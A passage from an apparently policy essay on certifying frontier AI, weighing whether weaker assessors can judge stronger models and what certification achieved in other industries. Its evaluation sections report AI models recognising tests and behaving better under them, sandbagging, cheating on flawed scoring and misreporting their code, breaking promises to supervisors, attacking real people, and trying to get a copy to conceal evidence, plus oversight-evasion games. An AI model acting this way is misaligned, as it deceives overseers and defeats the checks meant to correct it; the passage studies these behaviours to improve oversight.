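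The reply therefore works against people who call for a conditional halt but reject certification, though it fails as an argument against starting a halt. A city can close a cracked bridge before its engineers know how to repair it, and if they never find out, the bridge stays closed. Some supporters of a halt would likewise accept never building superintelligence if no one learns how to make it safe. That would mean giving up whatever good it might have done, in medicine for example, which people who think the danger is small will find hard to accept.

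Officials must decide when to end even a short suspension. FRONTIER's July version required every emergency order to state the conditions for lifting it, and required the Secretary to lift it once the developer met them. Officials would have had to write these conditions quickly for a single model, which would have been easier if certifiers had already developed and tested some criteria.

### Whether a partial check beats none

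Finally, supporters of certification reply that assessors can start examining developers now, whereas a licensing law may take years and a halt may never come. Even an imperfect assessment might find a stolen password or a test that someone dropped without saying so.

The critics answer that weak checks can displace strong ones. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than FRONTIER and could forestall stronger regulation. The first draft of California's SB 813 would have been a clearer example, because the protection in court it offered to developers of certified models would have weakened an existing check, the threat of a lawsuit.

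An invented example shows when the worry is justified. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 9% with no checks, 6% with certificates and 3% with a strong licensing law, whether or not there are certificates. If the law has an 80% chance of passing without certificates, the overall risk is 4.2%. Introducing certificates first raises the risk if it cuts the law's chance of passing to below 60%. But if the law has only a 50% chance without certificates, introducing them cannot raise the risk, even if it leaves the law no chance of passing.

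On these assumptions, a partial check is a good bet while stronger rules are unlikely, but a riskier one when they could pass. When Cihon and colleagues were writing in 2021, Congress was not close to licensing frontier AI. By December 2026 it had three serious bills before it, which gives the critics' warning more force than it would have had in 2021. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by ensuring that a certificate neither shields its holder from lawsuits nor overrides stricter laws. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although FRONTIER's first version would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting.

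Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the numbers. They think building superintelligence with anything like current methods is almost certain to kill everyone. If they are right, a certificate that catches a third of the faults would barely change the outcome, because one remaining fault is enough. The partial check is worth having only if, without it, some of the developers who pass would have failed in ways an assessor could see.

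## Whether human assessors can judge systems more capable than themselves

An assessor does not need to be as skilled as whoever they assess. A patient can tell that a surgeon operated on the wrong knee, for example, without knowing how to perform the surgery. How far this holds for AI depends on whether a system behaves the same way under assessment as it does elsewhere, and whether a weaker judge can tell its good work from its bad. Researchers have measured both, but mostly in small studies and often on models that have since been surpassed.

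### How often models suspect a test

In December 2026, AISI published results from testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do. AISI therefore had very few chances to observe the model when it did not suspect it was being tested.

The 96% counts every run in which the possibility came up, including any in which the model then behaved exactly as it would have anyway. cheema calls this consistency "evaluation invariance", and a model that had it could suspect it was being tested without making the test less valid. Anthropic's figure of 43% for the same model counts only transcripts in which the awareness appeared to shape a choice. The equivalent figures were 32% for Opus 5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The two organisations ran different tests,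 so subtracting one percentage from the other would not show how often suspicion was harmless. Anthropic's figure may also be too low. Its August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

OpenAI reported in December that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices may give the answers its evaluators expect. Besides fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and runs AI agents that look for misbehaviour.

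### What the suspicion changes

To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested matters, researchers have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour elsewhere. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made this comparison at OpenAI for six models. Their tests put an agent in the middle of a long task and confronted it with a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They compared the results with similar decisions in real use. All six models behaved worse in the tests, whereas most people worry that models will behave better when tested.

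In a second experiment, telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its performance a great deal, and the correct objective and an incorrect one had opposite effects. The models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. Suppose a hospital agent finds that it lacks permission to open a patient's file. It may look for a way around the restriction if it thinks the test is about persistence, but it will stop if it thinks the test is about respecting limits. This should worry a certifier even though the gap currently makes models look worse than they are, because a model that became better at guessing the objective could start to look better than it is.

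An informal experiment on a newer model found the more familiar effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They may not conflict with OpenAI's results, since the added line also hinted at what the test was measuring.

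Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming problem with flawed scoring, and in some runs it misreported what its own code did. It almost never cheated on most of peralice's other tests, so an assessor who had seen only the purpose-built tests would have judged it too favorably.

Anthropic suppressed one of a model's internal representations of being tested, according to a system card passage quoted in an online thread by Ivanov. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, to a rate above the normal rates of two earlier Claude models but below that of a third. Random changes to the model's internals had much smaller effects, so the rise was probably not just the result of disturbing the model.

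The largest effect on record comes from a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI of what models believe their graders want. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026) describes it in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* ("When AI learns to tailor its behaviour to its audience"). The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, so that one believed its grader rewarded finishing the task even by lying, and the other believed the grader rewarded honesty. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its task. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. A certificate based on the second copy's behaviour would therefore have reflected what that copy believed about its grader.

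Assessors cannot use these studies to correct a test score, because the effect varies with the model and the test. It can be large or negligible, and it can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### Failing a test tells an assessor more than passing it

Bad behaviour in a test still counts as evidence when the model suspected it was being tested. The best support for this is AISI's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a hacking evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies,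 and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this work, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed the test. After assessing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, since they might have learned to evade detection. It had grounds for this because the incidents OpenAI had disclosed included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

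A pass is little evidence that a model is sound if faulty models can recognise the test and usually pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault and that sound models always pass. If faulty models pass 20% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of a fault from 10% to about 2%. If they recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass cuts it only to about 9%. In both cases a failure would reveal the fault, because sound models never fail.

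Specialists disagree about how far to trust these tests. AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits for a May 2026 report, and they were divided over whether "honeypots", scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving, provide any meaningful evidence.

### Running out of hard tests

Tests of ability have a different weakness. A model that solves a problem has shown that it can, but one that fails may be unable to solve it or may be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* treats sandbagging as one of the two main ways that a model's awareness of being tested can distort results. The other is pretending to behave well.

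Even an honest model can be too capable for the available tests to measure its limits. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 to find the upper limit of its abilities, but did not find one. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, so its tests alone did not establish the finding.

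By September METR was assessing Mythos 5.2 through the same kind of outside access, plus a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It concluded that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. METR (2026) states that it worked unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit.

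An assessor also needs to know what result should fail a system. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 is below the company's second threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody has stated what number would cross it. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work experts did with the model would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for the previous model tested. Without a stated threshold, a certifier could report this increase accurately but have no basis for passing or failing the model.

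### Weaker judges and stronger models

When nobody can check an answer directly, the assessor needs help, most obviously from another AI. This has worked in easy cases for years. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable model. They did much better with its help than either they or the model had done alone.

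Debate is the most studied form of help. In October 2026 Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published one of the larger tests of it, with 507 decisions by human judges across five experiments. The main experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s.
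2. A judge with no expertise in the subject read one pair, chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence. About half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the wider topic.
3. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the pair, one defending the truth and the other the falsehood. Each had three turns of up to 100 words.
4. The judge read the debate and chose again.

The share of judges who were right rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The presence of an opponent seems to explain the gain, since accuracy did not improve in a comparison experiment where a single AI argued for one answer while the judge questioned it (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

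This is a real gain, but guessing would be right half the time. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, with 38 right before and 53 after, and in a group that small the true rate after a debate could be from about 47% to 67%. Groups of judges with weighted votes did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but they would still have certified the wrong answer about one time in three. The researchers also tested whether reading one debate helped judges on a related question. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a benefit that transfers, although their own statistics show that the rise could be due to chance.

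AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may also be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the minority with the right answer had been more confident.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) partly explains why results vary so much. It examined code and logic problems, where a program can confirm the right answer, and found that debate helped in three of five pairings of models. Debate worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and the rebuttals added nothing measurable. Before relying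 on an AI critic, a certifier can test with little effort whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks its claims.

The format of the exchange between the AIs may matter too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two AIs work through their disagreement together. With one pair of models, this raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but lowered those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. A certifier would have to know how capable its judges were before choosing a format.

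### How success falls as the gap widens

None of these experiments shows what happens as models pull further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate it by having AI models of varying ability play games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

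p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, and one 400 points behind about 9%.

In the game closest to a certifier's work, the opponent hides a malicious feature in a computer program, and the overseer inspects the code. The program must pass its normal tests but give a wrong answer on an input the opponent has chosen. More capable opponents won more often because their malicious features were more likely to work, although they were no better hidden. In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained no advantage. A wider gap in capability therefore does not weaken every kind of oversight equally.

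Engels and colleagues then examined whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in ability. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and four checks that each succeed 85% of the time all succeed only 52% of the time. The researchers calculated the best number of checks for a gap of 400 points in general ability, at which people prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times in eleven.

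| Game | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden player in Mafia, a party game of deception | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a simulated escape | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American aircraft standard of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. Their estimates are rough because they extend straight lines fitted to games between models from 2025 and earlier. People would have spotted many of the hidden features easily, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. All the overseers were also AI models, so the results don't show where a human assessor would fall on the scale. But they don't support the hope that a chain of AI assessors, each vouching for the next, would make a large gap safe.

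### Four teams and one hidden objective

In real assessments, people work in teams, with tools, and over days. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes the closest experiment. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a secret aim. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and taught it to exploit them. One of these supposed biases was a liking for chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate where it did not belong. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

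Four teams who knew nothing about the objective had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, much as a customer can. The three teams with full access all found the objective by searching the training data, examining the model's internals and probing its behaviour, but the fourth team failed to find it.

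The exercise shows that people can find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for, but it is weaker evidence about why they succeed. If exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access by luck alone. The successful teams also had an advantage that a certifier might lack, because the training data contained documents describing the biases the model was exploiting. If an objective emerged by accident, there might be no such documents. The model was also much less capable than those of late 2026.

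Even so, the result should trouble anyone who relies on present arrangements, because METR's pre-release access to Mythos 5.2, supplemented by some information from Anthropic, was closer to the fourth team's access than to that of the other three.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could give assessors evidence that does not depend on the model's outward behavior. Assessors need this evidence more as models get better at reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. An assessor who reads its written reasoning may therefore miss more of what matters.

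In a statement published on 3 December, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain its models completely and now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into readable text is going well, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

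The tools can already support a certifier's other evidence. If the hospital model passes a test and the readouts show no sign that it suspected it was being tested, the pass is stronger evidence. If the readouts do show suspicion, the assessor can suppress it, as Anthropic did, and run the test again. But a readout that shows no suspicion may have missed it, and without a known error rate the assessor cannot tell how much to rely on that readout.

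### What assessors could sign in December 2026

An assessor less capable than the hospital model could still certify things a hospital could use: that the model matched specialists on a stated set of cases, that it can do any task the assessor has watched it do, and that it has particular faults. Where people can check each answer, as with a formal proof, they could also certify work they could never have produced.

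The assessor could not honestly certify that the model has no hidden objective, that it lacks a dangerous ability once it has outgrown the available tests, or that it will treat patients as it treated test cases. A strong argument that a model is incapable of deception can fill much of this gap for less capable models, but no longer for the most capable ones. AISI's May report concludes that current oversight methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode. This is a problem for certification because a certificate usually has to remain true after it is issued.

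Two results would justify assessors in signing more. The first would be a measured gap between models' behavior in tests and in real use that stayed close to zero over several generations, including when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested. The second would be success in a larger version of the 2025 exercise, using models as capable as those now awaiting release and trained to hide the faults their makers had planted. Assessors who found all of 300 such faults could be about 95% confident that they would find at least 99% of similar faults. They still wouldn't know whether accidental faults are like planted ones, and could learn that only from incidents they failed to predict.

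## Whether certified processes have produced safer results in other industries

Process certification is useful only if careful processes tend to produce safe systems. Nobody has enough experience with frontier AI to say whether they do, but inspectors have visited chemical plants, factories and aircraft makers for decades.

The safety record of certified processes is hard to interpret because firms usually choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose certified factories have half as many accidents as uncertified ones. Certification may have made them safer, or they may have applied because they were already safe and could get the certificate easily. The economist Michael Spence described the second possibility in 1973, using college diplomas as his example. A diploma can identify productive workers even if college teaches them nothing, provided that a degree takes them less effort than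 it takes others and the extra pay is worth the effort only to them. *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (King, Lenox and Terlaak, 2005) applies this argument to certificates.

A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers may not care whether certification makes developers more careful or only identifies those that already were, since the certified supplier is probably safer either way. But a government should care a great deal, because if certification only identifies careful developers, requiring it of every developer may not make any of them more careful, and hospitals will no longer be able to use it to tell suppliers apart.

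### Management standards

King and colleagues studied ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it covers how a company runs itself. A certified plant needs environmental objectives, staff training, clear responsibilities and internal audits, but it does not have to meet any particular emissions level. A firm can also adopt these practices without applying for the certificate. Most earlier research had treated the two as the same thing, but King and colleagues used US government data on firms' environmental practices to separate them.

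Cihon and colleagues, summarising research on ISO 14001, report that certified companies were more likely to have the management practices, and that companies with the practices were more likely to improve their environmental performance. The first link is reassuring about symbol-substance decoupling, because outsiders could learn something true from the certificate. The two links together are weaker evidence that certification predicts cleaner plants, because their combined effect can be very small. In an invented example, 80% of certified plants and 50% of uncertified ones have a working management system, and 60% of plants with a working system improve, against 50% of those without. If certification matters only through the system, 58% of certified plants will improve and 55% of uncertified ones.

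*Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Michael Toffel, 2010) examined nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar ones that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell only slightly, however, and the total cost of injuries did not fall.

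Matching can only account for differences that researchers can see. A company that expects to win large customers may get certified because those customers ask for it, and would have grown anyway. ISO 9001 also isn't a safety standard, so a small effect on injuries isn't a strong criticism of it. But the small effect is a reason not to assume that a well-run company will also be safe in the respect that matters to you.

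### Schemes that attracted the wrong firms

Members of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme promised to improve their environmental, health and safety performance. In the years that researchers first studied, the programme neither required independent checks nor penalised members that broke the promise. Chemical companies set it up after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), it began in the US in 1989 as a response to the industry's poor public image.

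*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with the rest of the industry. The whole industry was getting cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. But *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that members were cutting their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because some firms will join for the reputation without doing the work.

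This study has the same weakness as the others. Firms with the dirtiest plants had the most to gain from joining, and their plants may have been harder to clean up, so members' slow progress does not show that membership slowed them down. Still, a hospital or a neighbour who took membership as a sign of faster improvement would have been wrong. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

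Third-party certification does not help much if the certifier hardly checks what it certifies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Benjamin Edelman compared popular websites with and without a privacy seal sold by the company TRUSTe, using data from a service that tested sites for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without. The gap remained when he looked only at more complex commercial sites. Sites with a rival seal that had somewhat stricter rules were slightly more trustworthy than sites with no seal.

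The tests measured more than the privacy practices the seal covered, so some of these sites may have met the seal's own requirements. But the seal clearly failed Spence's first condition, because it was no harder for a bad site to get than for a good one. Bad sites also had more use for it. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, said that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to carry out.

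### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, avoided self-selection by running a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its most polluting plants to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

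Plants reported paying about $480 for an audit on average, but the real cost of auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, was around $800. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

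- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

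Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit and 73% as just below it. The repeat readings found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

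Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and the same firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform did not succeed just by attracting more honest people. Jahn and colleagues' calculations for food certifiers help explain why it worked. Random assignment removed the risk that a strict auditor would lose the client, and repeat readings made falsification more likely to be caught. If each reading has a one in five chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

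About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to enforcement, because honest audits changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

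This is the best evidence available that the design of an audit scheme can change real outcomes, but it has limits. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although auditors' reported readings rose noticeably when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Part of the measured effect on pollution comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect by a third to almost a half. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the people repeating the readings might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures tentative.

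### Who picks and pays the assessors of AI

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited firm did not hire its own auditor. The same is true of frontier AI, although METR, its best-known assessor, has gone further than most to avoid taking money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

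Its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is an example of independence on these terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two of the investigators came from METR and the third from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no fee, and analysed the records with free credits from OpenAI.

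| | Ordinary Gujarat audit | Gujarat trial | Inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | The plant | The researchers, at random | OpenAI and the investigators, by agreement |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund | No fee, but OpenAI supplied the credits |
| Who repeated the work | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, for a random fifth of readings | Nobody, as far as the published terms show |

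OpenAI cooperated with the investigators. It invited them back twice when the first data proved too limited, and it gave them more than a thousand transcripts. But it also had the right to remove any non-public information from their report, except the terms of the engagement. The investigators kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and they reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A certifier would also need to know whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, but the agreed questions covered none of these.

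The credits are probably a smaller problem than the access. A donor could cover the roughly $400,000 they were worth, but only OpenAI can open its own records, and an assessor that embarrasses the company may not be given access again. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its reliance on good working relationships with companies affected how it designed that assessment, including a "silent exit option" for participants. A reader commenting on the forum version of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that the NTSB, which investigates American air crashes, gets to an airline.

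The accord between competing AI companies does not address auditors' independence, but the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something close to the Gujarat design. It calls for a federal body that would accredit auditors, pool fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal's weak point is that developers would opt in to the fees, so one with something to hide could stay out, whereas the plants in Gujarat had no choice about their auditor. Europe instead appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, as Stan reports.

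Governments could also do the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies were more involved where the possible harm was severe, the risks uncertain and the information sensitive. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and leave much of the checking of management and security to supervised private auditors. The study did not measure how well the audits worked, so it cannot show that public auditors do better. One of its examples of heavy public involvement is aircraft certification.

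### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's most popular airliner. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights a single sensor gave false readings, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

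Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The original design would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, moving part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

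FAA guidance calls for stricter precautions against failures with worse consequences. A "major" failure should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "catastrophic" one less than once in a billion. No single fault should be able to cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which made it acceptable for the system to rely on one sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds.

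Boeing had reason to doubt this assumption. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. The NTSB found that Boeing tested the assumption without simulating the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The crews who crashed had to work out the problem while several warnings were active.

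The FAA was badly placed to notice, partly because it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf, a common arrangement in aviation. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about how far the software's role had grown. Those officials, who were responsible for training requirements, then approved training that did not mention MCAS.

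The MAX seems better described as a case of symbol-substance decoupling than of means-ends decoupling. Under the existing guidance, no single fault should have been able to cause a catastrophe. That criterion was sound, but the plane was certified as meeting it when it did not. People often describe the MAX as a plane that met the rules and crashed anyway, which would be means-ends decoupling. There was some of that too, because the accepted method for showing compliance let Boeing use a standard reaction time without testing it under realistic conditions.

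AI developers make similar assumptions about people. OpenAI, for example, sets a half-hour limit for judging serious alerts, and an assessor should test that limit with tired staff who have a dozen other alerts on the screen.

In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but nobody acted on this finding firmly enough. The agency had warned pilots about the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later. American regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they detect a problem.

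### How far the record carries over

The lessons about assessors' incentives apply well to AI, because a strict auditor can lose a client in any industry. Letting a developer choose its assessor or edit the assessor's report is no safer in AI than elsewhere. The pressure on assessors is, if anything, greater in AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a lost client is hard to replace.

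Repeat checks would only partly work for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could put its instruments in the same chimney and measure what the first should have reported. An AI assessor's work on computing bills, access logs and test records can be checked in the same way. But if a model recognises alignment tests and behaves well in them, the second team may get the same misleading result as the first, and an accuracy bonus would reward both assessors for the same mistake.

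Regulators and engineers in the other industries also knew roughly what they were aiming for. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and auditors had standard ways to measure it. Aviation's rule against relying on a single part came from long experience with parts that broke. After the MAX crashes, investigators could recover the flight recorders and identify the cause, and regulators could require a repair before the remaining planes flew again. The two crashes were terrible, but the industry survived and could apply the lessons. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people would not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

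Certifiers can study AI failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, to learn which practices work for isolating agents, monitoring them and reporting incidents, much as the aviation industry learned from crashes. They can learn much less from these failures about whether a training method will give a far more capable system acceptable goals.

Even for the practices that developers can learn about, researchers will struggle to prove that certification helps. There are too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's. Suppose five certified developers each had a 30% chance of a serious incident and five uncertified ones each had a 60% chance. A standard statistical test would detect that difference less than one time in ten. There are far more ordinary AI businesses, such as hospital suppliers, so a government could run a trial among them by randomly assigning assessors to some and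 letting the rest choose their own.

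## How a certificate could change a rival developer's choices

A rival developer could use the same certificate that hospitals would use to choose a supplier to decide how careful to be. Cihon and colleagues suggested in 2021 that this might help competitors trust one another. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

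### Why cautious developers cut corners

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) how companies that all prefer caution can still end up reckless. A company that spends less on safety finishes sooner, and finishing first may bring it customers, data and scarce staff. Its competitors then cut their own safety work to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug very expensive for its maker.

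All this assumes that being first is worth a good deal, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be. Companies that arrive late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better. Askell and colleagues also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, and they warn that treating companies this way can make them behave that way.

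Suppose two developers must each decide whether to follow a standard, such as two months of safety tests before they use a new model in their own research. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one developer, and the other faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds to the standard | The rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer holds to the standard** | 4 | 0 |
| **The developer cuts corners** | 3 | 2 |

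Holding alone is the worst outcome, because the developer falls behind and still faces the danger from its rival's model. But a developer that cheats on a careful rival gets 3, less than the 4 it gets when both hold, so it will cut corners only if it fears that its rival will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

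Let p be the probability that the rival holds. Holding is worth 4p on average, and cutting corners is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. So holding pays only if

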